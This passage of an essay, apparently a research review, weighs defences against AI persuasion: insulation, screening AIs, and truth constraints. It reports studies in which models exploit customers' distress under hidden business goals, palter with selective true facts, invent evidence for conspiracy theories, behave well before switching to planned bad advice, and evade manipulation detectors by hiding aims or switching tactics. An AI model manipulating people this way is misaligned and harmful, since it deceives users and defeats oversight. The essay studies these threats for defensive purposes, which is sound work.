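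California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 by barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

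The Californian rule is a weak defence against persuasion. Three hours is long enough for a dozen conversations of the length Hackenburg and colleagues tested. A reminder that the companion is an AI resembles the labels that had no measurable effect in experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Ibrahim and colleagues. But lawmakers were mainly concerned with self-harm and sexual content, and a break may help a lonely teenager in ways unrelated to persuasion.

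Character.AI's rule does insulate teenagers from its chatbots, but they can get around it, as in the Facebook experiment. A 15-year-old can give a false age, find another companion, or have the same conversation with a general-purpose assistant. Usage figures could show whether teenagers had left the service, but not where they went or whether anyone had less influence over them. To find out, researchers would need to introduce a limit for a random group first and track both groups across every app they use. It would be useful to know whether the teenagers replaced the companion with friends or with another chatbot, because a friend can argue back and has a life outside the conversation.

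Even if a ban worked well for teenagers, that would not settle what to do about adults. A 15-year-old has parents and teachers who can supply the arguments that the ban removes, and the ban ends at a set age. The daughter, as an adult, is entitled to ask anyone she likes about her own promise.

### Whether shelter weakens people

The oldest objection to shielding people from persuasive content is that it makes them easier to persuade once the shielding ends. McGuire made the idea famous by comparing such people to a body raised in a germ-free environment. The objection contains two claims. One is that a belief is fragile if its owner has never had to defend it. The other is that people sheltered from persuasion will be easier to persuade in general.

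McGuire's results support only the first claim. Beliefs the students had never defended weakened far more than those for which the same students had seen the objections answered. Their upbringing and general ability to resist were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how well prepared they were on each belief. McGuire's results suggest that the daughter's belief about care homes will be fragile if she avoids every argument about them, but give no reason to expect her to become gullible about her pension.

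Alexander supports the second claim by suggesting that very clever engineers may be vulnerable to extremist ideas because nobody has ever out-argued them, so they have never learned that a convincing case can be wrong. On this account, they accept a good argument for terrorism that someone with more experience of losing arguments would shrug off. This is a guess about why engineers seem to be common among terrorists, and Alexander mentions a rival explanation, that engineering trains people to see the world in black and white. His own history fits the idea better, since he became wary only after several cranks had convinced him of incompatible things. A filter that blocked all of them would have kept him from learning to be wary.

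Some experimental evidence also supports this. People in the quiz experiments of Liu and colleagues seem to have learned some resistance by catching the AI out, and someone who avoided the AI would have missed this practice. But missing it would not in itself make a person less resistant than before, and nobody in those experiments had been sheltered beforehand.

The Facebook experiment accidentally came closer to testing whether a few weeks of shelter makes people easier to persuade. Meta restored the accounts the day after the election, just as claims that the vote had been stolen were spreading on social media. If shelter had this effect, people returning to Facebook should have been more likely to accept these claims than people who had been there throughout October. When Allcott and colleagues surveyed both groups again in December, they found no significant difference in how legitimate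 people thought the election was. People who had been away also trusted political information from Facebook slightly less at the end of the six weeks, and they used the platform less after getting their accounts back.

This is only mild evidence against the general claim. Five extra weeks away from Facebook is very short compared with years of using it, and the returning users had spent less time among the false claims. They had also heard plenty about politics elsewhere. We can infer little from this result about a child who grows up with an AI that removes every opposing view.

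Researchers could test this properly by randomly assigning some volunteers to avoid AI conversations about contested questions for six months, then having everyone talk to the same persuasive AI. These final conversations would cover some questions that the control group had already discussed with AI and some that nobody had. If the sheltered group changed their minds more than the control group only on the first kind, McGuire's narrower claim would be enough to explain it. If they did so on both, shelter would have weakened their resistance more generally. Half the conversations should contain sound arguments, to help distinguish weaker resistance from greater open-mindedness, which would also lead people to change their minds more.

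Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to plan around the narrower claim, which still matters for the daughter. Suppose she avoids the assistant for a month and then visits a care home, where the manager asks how often her mother falls. She could be hearing the best argument against her view for the first time while deciding whether to sign a contract. But she can hear the arguments before that visit without going back to the assistant. Her mother's doctor could explain the risk of falls, and a friend who has moved a parent into a home could tell her why.

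## Screening messages with an AI of one's own

A doctor and a friend can tell the daughter what they know, but they can't be there whenever she talks to the assistant. An AI that worked for her could read each of the assistant's replies before she did, then pass it on, add a note or hold it back. This is still insulation, but it is more selective than avoiding the assistant, because the AI only has to remove what would mislead her.

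Suppose the assistant sends her the price of a room, a statistic about how often people with dementia fall at home, and a remark that a loving daughter would not wait for the next fall. Her AI might pass on the price unchanged and add the rate of falls in care homes to the statistic. It might replace the remark with a note saying that the original contained pressure but no information, and let her read the original if she asked. The argument about her promise would be harder to screen, because her AI would have to decide whether it was an honest reason or part of the pitch.

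Her AI would also have to serve her interests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept the tool behind their animated watchdog separate from the chatbot it monitored, so that the chatbot company's incentives would not affect the tool. They used a model that anyone can download so a later version could run on the user's own device. Privacy matters because a screening AI reads everything, and in a survey they cite, 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

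### Christiano's argument for parity

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated this kind of screening in 2021, in the comments on *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano's sketch of a future where society handles AI fairly competently and things still go badly. Dai asked how the people in the story avoided persuasive AI without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and machines. Christiano answered that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him each message's intended effect.

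His main argument was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Suppose an attacker drafts a hundred messages and sends the daughter the one most likely to make her sign the contract. To choose it, the attacker has to estimate how she would react to each draft. An equally capable AI working for her can make the same estimate about the message that arrives, and warn her if she would probably sign for a reason she would not endorse. The daughter doesn't need the attacker's skill, so this defence could work even against an AI far more persuasive than any human, as long as her own AI is as capable as the attacker.

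Her AI's response would depend on the kind of attack. If a message would lead her to a false conclusion, her AI could explain the error. If it contained a threat, her AI could help her follow whatever policy on threats she had already chosen.

Christiano thought filtering would be only a minor part of the defence. He would ignore most messages from strangers, and people who wanted his attention would have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. Attacks would be costly even if defenders caught only a few, or caught them late. For example, a care-home company that had to refund every contract signed after a misleading pitch would have less reason to mislead anyone. Christiano acknowledged that a defender has to guard every weak point while an attacker needs only one. He compared the problem to computer security, and thought it was not especially hard in principle but might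 still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

### What an informed AI can correct

In Christiano's more formal version of the argument, an AI tries to estimate what a person would conclude if she thought carefully under good conditions, but it can only observe what she actually concludes. An attacker sends her a message to distort her conclusion, hoping to distort the AI's estimate too. Christiano argued that if the AI has all the attacker's information, including the fact that the attacker sent the message, the attacker cannot push the estimate in a direction the attacker can predict.

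An example with numbers shows why. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a person calls it true 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. When she says "true", her AI should be 80% confident in the claim. Now suppose a manipulative message raises those rates to 95% and 75%. An AI that knows this will calculate:

P(claim is true, given that she says "true") = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.475 / 0.85 ≈ 0.56

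She now says "true" 85% of the time overall, and 75% of the time even when the claim is false, so that answer is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. If she says "false" despite the message, the AI's confidence in the claim falls to about 0.17. Averaged over both answers, its confidence is still 0.50, so the attacker has gained nothing. An AI that has no information about the manipulation will still use 0.80 for "true" and 0.20 for "false", and its average confidence will rise to 0.71. The table also includes an AI that assigns equal probability to the message being manipulative or harmless.

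| What the AI thinks of the message | Confidence after "true" | Confidence after "false" | Average if the message is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

This follows from a general rule of probability. If an AI could foresee that its confidence would rise, it should raise it immediately, leaving no further rise to foresee. An attacker who knows no more than the AI can't foresee a rise either.

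The attacker can still do damage, though, because the message lowers the share of the person's answers that are right from 80% to 60%. Her AI can avoid being misled on average, but it can't recover the information that the message destroyed. Christiano similarly pointed out that reading the message makes her judgement less informative. The calculation also protects only the AI's estimate. She still believes what the message led her to believe, and her AI would have to persuade her back to change that. So it is better to catch such a message before she reads it.

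In the last row of the table, the AI is unsure whether the message is an attack, and its suspicion reduces the attacker's gain from 21 points to 8. But if the message was harmless, the same suspicion leaves the AI's average confidence at 0.42, 8 points too low, so honest senders lose influence simply because the AI can't rule out an attack.

### Philosophical errors and honest changes of mind

This reasoning does not clearly cover the attack Dai had in mind. An AI could imitate an ordinary conversation about philosophy or ethics while choosing every remark to lead the listener to a particular conclusion. Its argument might depend on a false philosophical claim that neither the listener nor her AI could recognise as false. An AI can look up how often people fall in care homes, but to check an argument about what a promise requires, it would need to know which kinds of philosophical reasoning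 reliably lead to the truth. Dai thinks nobody has worked that out. The attacker only needs to know which arguments people find convincing. The daughter's AI might therefore know everything the attacker knew, predict correctly that the argument would change her mind, and still be unable to tell whether it should.

Dai imagined that Christiano's AI might filter messages by modeling what Dai would naturally say and treating anything unusual as a sign that a persuasive AI had influenced him. But people also change their minds honestly, sometimes in unexpected ways. Dai pictured his own AI warning him that telling Christiano about a new idea would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and might eventually lead it to block him. He would then have a reason to keep the idea to himself.

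If everyone used such filters, moral progress would depend more on the filters' predictions of what people would say than on what people thought. Dai added that mistakes in the early filters might be impossible to correct, because nobody could tell whether someone proposing a better filter was trying to help or to attack.

Christiano replied that he would look at a message's content and the effect it will have, rather than guess whether its sender had been compromised. If the daughter's brother had always opposed care homes but changed his mind after visiting one, her AI would check what he reported about the visit, not whether he sounded like himself.

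Christiano also described how a defender might catch the attack Dai had in mind. If the attacker drafts several natural remarks each time and sends the one that most favours its conclusion, no single remark would look suspicious. But after a few of them, the defender would notice that the errors all pointed the same way.

This works well when the honest case is balanced. If half of what people would naturally say about care homes is favourable, an attacker who picks the best of four drafts can send a favourable remark 94% of the time. Four favourable remarks in a row are then about 12 times as likely from the attacker as from an honest speaker. But if the honest case is strong, with nine out of ten natural remarks favourable, an honest speaker will make four favourable remarks in a row 66% of the time, nearly as often as an attacker with a balanced case (77%). The defender sees only the remarks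 that arrive, so it can hardly tell these two apart.

Christiano recognised this difficulty but thought it would arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the listener and her AI do not. This is often so, as with the company's records of falls or whatever the brother has noticed about their mother.

For questions about values, Christiano suggested that people tell their AI not to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good, and rely on carefully chosen sources instead. He also hoped to postpone most moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change, in line with his proposal to separate deliberation from competition. He worried more that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them from the arguments.

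Christiano concedes a lot in these replies. His argument works best for messages whose errors an AI can identify, such as false claims and misleading statistics. For moral argument among people who do not fully trust one another, his advice amounts to choosing sources carefully or waiting, which leaves Dai's objection unanswered. The daughter can choose whom to listen to, but her mother is falling twice a week, so she can't wait for better conditions.

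### How well AI detects manipulation

Parity requires the daughter's AI to have roughly the attacker's skill and information, including what the attacker knows about her and other people. The AI must also be loyal to her and have some idea of what she would conclude under good conditions, which Christiano admitted nobody has defined. Experiments can test only some of these requirements, mainly whether AI has the necessary skill.

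Older models were poor at detecting manipulation. *MentalManip* (2024) reports that language models tended to mistake general toxicity for manipulation. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) found that models easily spotted appeals to fear or authority but often missed red herrings and attacks on someone's reputation. These models would have caught a crude version of the care-home pitch and missed a statistic that was true but irrelevant.

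The most thorough recent test, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied assistants that businesses put on their websites. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without contrary instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations. Fourteen of the models promoted what they were told to, and 12 used a customer's distress or money worries to do it.

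Jiang and colleagues then tested whether another AI could tell, from the conversation alone, which sales pitches exploited what the customer had revealed. Smaller models trained for the task were right 79% of the time when they read only the reply, and 83% when they also read the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged 62% at best, where guessing would score 50%.

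This counts against a simple version of parity. Gemini 3.6 Flash readily exploited customers when told to sell, but when the researchers used it as a judge, it was right about replies from Google's models, including its own, only 58% of the time. A model can evidently manipulate people without being able to recognise manipulation when asked, though the trained detectors show that models can learn to recognise it. Information matters too. To label the replies, the researchers used two other models that knew which option the business wanted to promote and checked each reply sentence by sentence. When the two models agreed with each other, and two human annotators also agreed with each other, the models' label matched the humans' 96% of the time. Christiano assumes that the defender knows what the attacker knows, and here knowing the goal probably helped a great deal.

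A customer's AI usually won't know the business's goal and would have to infer it. When the business told its assistant to hide that goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors trained on open sales pitches could hardly tell whether a push came from the business or was the model's own advice (AUC 0.53 to 0.61). Two human annotators did little better, with 56% and 66% right. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction, including the hidden one, raised the AUC to 0.84 on models they had not seen. This is encouraging for defenders who can roughly foresee how attackers will hide their aims. But the original detectors scored 0.48, no better than guessing, against a style missing from their training, in which the assistant gave only plain facts.

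The detectors missed more exploitation when customers had revealed a weakness, perhaps because comforting a distressed person and taking advantage of her distress involve many of the same words. Jiang and colleagues also counted a reply as exploitative only if it used something the customer had said about herself. If the care-home assistant left the rate of falls in care homes out of its reply to the daughter, these detectors would classify that reply as ordinary salesmanship.

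Christiano's argument also depends on an AI being able to predict what a message will do to a particular reader. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this on conversations in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and, in most cases, the model had a hidden aim. Existing tools for detecting manipulation barely predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The best of them, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

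Four language models predicted each person's final belief from the transcript and the starting belief. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But the best model, GPT-4o, was off by an average of 14 points on the 0–100 scale, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for everyone. Giving the models people's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

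If an attacker can't predict individual reactions either, it can't choose messages as precisely as Christiano imagined, and in that sense the two sides are still equal. But the attacker may not need predictions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people largely by presenting many relevant facts, which it could do without predicting how any one person would react. A defender that looked for signs of a calculated plan would find none, but it could still point out that all the facts supported the same side.

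### Advice from a second AI

Imperfect detection can still help people make better decisions. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave users a second AI, called a warden, that read the conversation and could send them private notes after each turn. It could not block or change anything. In a preregistered experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim that went against the better choice. It achieved this aim 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

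The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden aim, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one in five conversations is manipulative. That threshold is lower if being manipulated is worse than ignoring good advice, and it is very approximate because the study had only 120 people.

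The warden helped least with hiring, where it reduced the manipulative AI's success by 19 points, a difference that could be due to chance. It also tended to mistake an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. The daughter's decision resembles the hiring one, since she has to weigh her mother's safety against her mother's wish to stay at home. In the investment task, the warden made cautious people more cautious and treated honest advice about the best average return as possible manipulation. So a screening AI can have its own bias, which its user may be even less likely to notice than a salesman's.

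*LLM Wardens* also offers the most direct test of whether the defending AI has to be as capable as the one it guards against. In the experiment with people, the warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it monitored. The researchers then varied the warden's strength across thousands of simulated conversations in which another language model played the user.

| Warden in the simulations | How often the manipulative AI succeeded |
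|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the manipulative AI | 10.8% |

Even the weakest wardens prevented more than half of the manipulation, and matching the attacker added fairly little. A useful warden therefore doesn't seem to need to match the attacker, at least against the attackers tested here. A warden has some advantages over the user: it has no stake in the decision, the attacker isn't trying to win it over, and its only task is to look for manipulation. But the simulated users were not much like people, and the harm to honest advice was greater than in the real experiment, at 14.8 points. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, though not as well as the best.

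Wachowiak and colleagues could not tell how much of the benefit for real users came from the content of the warden's notes rather than from the presence of a warden or an alert. If the content matters, the warden can point out a particular problem without affecting the rest of the conversation. But if any alert would work as well, the warden will probably have the same drawbacks as other warnings.

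### Constraining the speaker

Screening lets the persuader say anything and tries to deal with the results. The alternative is to restrict what the persuader may say. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple restriction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, as part of four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale, with effect sizes in brackets.

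| Version of GPT-4o | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 (1.19) | −12.1 (1.06) |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 (1.03) | −12.9 (1.11) |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 (0.38) | −11.0 (0.92) |

The effect sizes look very large compared with others in this field because everyone started out unsure, so initial beliefs varied little. The changes in points are a better guide. Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, although fact-checking found 91% of the theories false across the first four experiments. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model argued for the theories just as readily. People also thought the AI made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when promoting a theory than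 when refuting one.

Truth did have some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote social media posts about their theory, and hearing it refuted changed what they were willing to post much more than hearing it promoted did.

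The accuracy instruction reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by about three-fifths and had no clear effect on the AI's ability to refute them. Few other defences have been as selective. A warning may weaken good and bad arguments alike, and the warden made people ignore some honest advice. The instruction worked partly because the AI abandoned its task in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. In these, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did carry out the task, it was about two-thirds as persuasive as without the instruction. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

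A restriction like this depends on whoever controls the AI. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models, with their normal safeguards, permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, so people meant to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less. This shows that a developer can build a model that resists being used to mislead people. But someone who wants to mislead people can choose a different model, and the listener has no say in that choice, so only screening works without the speaker's cooperation.

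The experiments also show that a correction can work after people have been misled. Participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI had misled them, and then had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. One participant who began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour was 99% sure after the first conversation and 10% sure after the second. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A screening AI that failed to stop a misleading message could therefore still repair much of the harm, at least if it acted at once and had false claims to rebut. The result also shows how much power the provider of the daughter's AI would have, because that AI would have the last word in every conversation, and people seem to be about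 as easy to persuade at that point as at the start.

### When every claim is true

Costello and colleagues also found that the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points in the one with the accuracy instruction. The AI did this by paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them.

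The accuracy instruction would probably help the daughter less than it helped people discussing conspiracy theories. Most of those theories were false, so an AI that had to be accurate soon ran short of good arguments for them. But there are many accurate points both for and against care homes, so an assistant limited to the truth could still present only one side.

Here a screening AI has an advantage, because it can add what the speaker left out. It only has to recognise that a claim about falls at home is incomplete without the rate in care homes, and find that rate. It doesn't have to decide whether the assistant meant to mislead her, the judgement current detectors are worst at when a business hides its aim. An honest assistant that forgot to mention the rate would get the same note, and no good argument would be lost. The main difficulty is that some of the missing facts may be in the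 company's private records. In that case, a law requiring the company to publish them would help more than a cleverer AI.

The argument about her promise can't be completed by looking something up. Her AI could give her a counterargument, but it would choose which one and how forcefully to put it, and she might be persuaded by its skill instead of the assistant's. Rebuttals could also discourage people who mean well. If her brother knew that her AI would attach an expert rebuttal to everything he wrote to her about their mother, he might stop writing. She could avoid much of this by letting her AI add missing facts whenever it finds them, but telling it not to comment on what she owes her mother unless she asks.

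## Whether either defence holds against a persuader that adapts

An adaptive persuader changes its approach in response to the target and the target's defences. The company behind the care-home assistant, for example, can see which conversations end in a signed contract and adjust the assistant to produce more like them. If the assistant's methods change, someone can update a screening AI overnight, but a lesson the daughter learned last month stays as it was.

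Nearly every experiment on resistance has used a persuader that did not adapt to the defence, so the results may overstate how well the defence would protect people once persuaders had studied it. A simple model illustrates, but does not forecast, how much of that protection could disappear.

### How much stronger the persuader would have to be

Suppose an AI shifts an undefended person by P points towards a view she has no good reason to adopt, and training removes a share r of that shift. What remains is:

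Shift after training = P(1 − r)

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the chatbot's intent cut the shift from 12.6 points to 6.3, so r, the fraction of the shift removed, was 0.5. A chatbot twice as persuasive would bring the shift back to 12.6. In general, an AI has to become 1/(1 − r) times as persuasive to cancel the reduction. For Orchinik and Rand's warning, with r = 0.48, that is about 1.9 times.

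This is a large improvement but a plausible one. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters and 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people. Simon points out that additional training aimed at persuasion made models more persuasive than increasing their size did. The choice between two existing models may also matter a good deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had two models argue against people's opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82, although both estimates are imprecise.

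In the model, r stays the same as P grows. In practice, r might rise, because people who notice a harder push may resist it more. It might also fall, if the AI has become more persuasive by finding ways around the training.

### Changing the approach

A persuader may not need to become stronger if it can switch to a tactic the training did not cover. Suppose the care-home assistant can either present a long list of safety statistics, which would move an untrained person by 12 points, or tell the story of a family who waited too long, which would move her by 9. Training that halves the effect of the statistics, to 6 points, may take only a tenth off the effect of the story, leaving it at about 8.

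| Approach | No training | Training aimed at statistics | Broader training that removes 35% of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 12 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Story | 9 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Shift if the AI picks the better approach | 12 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

After the targeted training, the AI switches to the story and still gains 8.1 points. A researcher who tested people only against the statistics would report that training had halved the AI's influence, when the true reduction was about a third. The broader training looks worse in that test but protects people slightly better against an AI that can choose between the two tactics.

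McGuire's single-session experiment showed this weakness, since refutations alone gave students no protection against arguments the refutations did not answer. An attacker who knew which arguments the students had seen refuted could have used different ones without losing any persuasive effect. The later experiments that Banas and Rains pooled showed no such gap between answered and unanswered arguments, so inoculation may usually protect more broadly than it did in McGuire's experiment.

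A general warning may also be hard to evade, since it isn't tied to a particular tactic. In their first experiment, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the AI to use either facts or emotional appeals. Across both experiments, the warning's effect did not differ significantly by strategy or topic. If that is right, an AI would gain little by switching between facts and emotion. But the separate estimates are imprecise, and nobody had chosen either strategy because it worked on people who had read the warning.

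An AI could also try to stop people from using what they have learned. Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they think they can't persuade. If an assistant presented its view as fixed, a trained person might therefore not bother to make the good counterarguments she has.

The company might even stop trying to change the daughter's opinion, since it only needs her signature. In the second experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.85), but not with changes in what they did (−0.16). If the assistant offered to fill in the forms and book a van for Saturday, training in how to evaluate claims would not help her much.

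### When insulation does better

Now suppose the daughter relies on insulation. Let e be the share of the persuasion that still gets through, for example because her brother repeats it. Let v be the share by which shelter makes her more vulnerable to whatever reaches her. If the effects of persuasion add up, so that half as much has half the effect, then:

Shift after insulation = eP(1 + v)

Insulation beats training when e(1 + v) < 1 − r

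P has dropped out of the comparison, so a more persuasive AI weakens both defences by the same proportion and doesn't change which is better. With r = 0.48 and v = 0.5, insulation is better only if e is below 0.52 / 1.5, or about 0.35. The table shows how this limit depends on r and v. Its second row uses the example above, in which the AI responded to training by switching from statistics to a story.

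| Share removed by training (r) | Limit on e if shelter does no harm (v = 0) | If v = 0.5 | If v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.325, after the AI switches approach | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 0, training has stopped working | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An AI that learns to get around training therefore makes insulation look better, but persuaders can adapt to insulation too. A company that can't reach the daughter through her assistant could advertise to her brother or leave leaflets at the doctor's surgery, which would raise e.

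The condition also doesn't account for the good arguments that each defence blocks or weakens. A barrier that lets through 35% of everything blocks 65% of the sound arguments, whereas training that weakened all arguments equally would reduce the effect of sound ones by 48%. The daughter might accept more risk of manipulation for a better chance of hearing the argument about her promise. She could also use both defences. If their effects multiply, they would leave 0.35 × 1.5 × 0.52, or about 27%, of the original shift.

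### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

| Quantity | Closest measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| P | About 13 points after one text conversation | Participants were paid to take part, and most of the effect faded |
| r | About 0.5 for a warning just before the conversation | The AI did not adapt to the warning |
| r for different approaches | No clear difference between facts and emotional appeals | Imprecise, and only two approaches |
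| e | About 0.96 for political information after leaving Facebook | Based on people's own reports, and not about AI |
| v | None | The value of 0.5 is a guess |

The figure for e, 0.96, comes from the Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues. At that value, insulation would be less effective than almost any training that worked at all. Someone who gets most of her advice from one assistant could reach a much lower e by giving up the assistant, but nobody has measured that figure.

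The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about two-thirds fewer claims, but its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. A filter that let through a third of an assistant's claims might therefore leave about 70% of its influence, twice the limit of 0.35.

Small amounts of persuasion over longer periods may do much less than this suggests. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, 3,160 Americans used a custom-built assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told some assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had a single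 openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people with the secretly persuasive assistant never came across the subject. Among those it reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People with more opportunities for the subject to come up had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions shifted no more.

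This last result is weak evidence that repeated persuasion doesn't accumulate, because the experiment could hardly have detected accumulation. The most exposed third of people had about 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, and the least exposed had about 0.8. If every conversation had the same small effect, these groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment can't distinguish from zero. The effect may also have faded, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey.

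### A test that nobody seems to have run

The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not respond to the disclosure by, for example, admitting at the start that it had instructions to persuade, or offering a few arguments for the other side to win back trust. It could still answer objections as people typed them, so the remaining 6.3 points already include the adaptation that happens in any conversation. No one had tested many openings on people who had read the disclosure and kept the one that worked best.

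Researchers have built AI persuaders that improve with practice, but the practice has mostly been on other language models. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that no single psychological strategy worked best in every situation, and that training a model to choose its strategy made it more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), persuaders tried to move a small model along a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support. The largest average gain was 0.23 steps with one message and 1.27 steps with three rounds to adapt.

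*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how each message changed a simulated target's beliefs. The persuader learned to find out what was holding the target back before trying to change its mind, and the skill carried over to target models that weren't used in training. An assistant with this skill might ask the daughter what worries her most and then argue only about that. But simulated people can be poor substitutes for real ones, as Wachowiak and colleagues found with their wardens.

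*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested an optimised adversary on people. Twenty-five teams made decisions with help from an AI assistant that behaved well for the first ten rounds. For the next 15, it used a model of how people behave to plan bad advice. The teams scored lower on average than expected from their first ten rounds. An attacker that had learned its model of people from data did more damage than one that relied on a theory from cognitive science.

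This shows that good behaviour at the start is weak evidence that an assistant is safe, which matters for the daughter's plan to test hers on facts she already knows. These teams had not been trained to resist persuasion, so the result doesn't show what an optimised attacker can do to people who have. No published experiment appears to have tested that.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would train half of a large group to resist persuasion, let an AI practise on some of the trained people, and keep whatever changes made it more persuasive. They would then test the original and improved versions on trained and untrained people who had not taken part in the practice. If training reduced the original AI's effect by half but the improved AI's effect by only a tenth, the first figure would be little use for planning. In some conversations, the AI should argue for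 well-supported conclusions, to check whether training also makes people resist good reasons. A low-stakes subject, such as which kind of kettle to buy, would keep the risk to participants low.

### Lessons about tactics against an AI that uses facts

Many resistance lessons teach people to spot emotional manipulation or bad reasoning, but AI persuades most effectively by presenting many relevant facts. If the assistant gives the daughter ten calm, accurate statements in favour of care homes, a lesson about scare stories won't help her find anything wrong, because the assistant isn't using them.

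Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that most evidence for prebunking comes from static material such as headlines and posts, and that it is unclear whether the benefit extends to conversations that mix helpful replies with manipulative ones. The daughter can't reject everything the assistant writes, because she needs the prices and visiting hours.

Even a lesson about the right features might not be enough. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan explain in *Can AI persuade us?* that people tend to take fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise. People may keep relying on these signs even when they know that an AI can produce them without being right, which Hinds and colleagues call a recognition-behaviour gap. So the daughter might understand that a long answer isn't necessarily reliable, yet still find it reassuring.

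Lessons about emotional tactics could still be useful as a second line of defence. In the earlier example, training against statistics led the AI to use a story instead. If another lesson cut the story's effect by a third, from 9 points to 6, the AI would gain nothing by switching. This lesson would look useless in an experiment where the AI used only facts, because it works by weakening the tactic the AI would turn to once facts stopped working.

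The most promising lesson for resisting a persuader that uses facts is to ask what is missing, since that applies however calm or accurate the speaker is. Disclosure of intent may prompt people to ask this, which could explain why it worked against a chatbot that relied on evidence. But an adaptive persuader can also affect which evidence exists. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts the selective gathering of true facts as persuasion. For example, a chain of care homes could count falls only in the homes where it expected good results. If the daughter asked for the rate of falls, the assistant would honestly report the figure it had, and no one would have collected figures for the other homes.

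### Whether human values break under pressure

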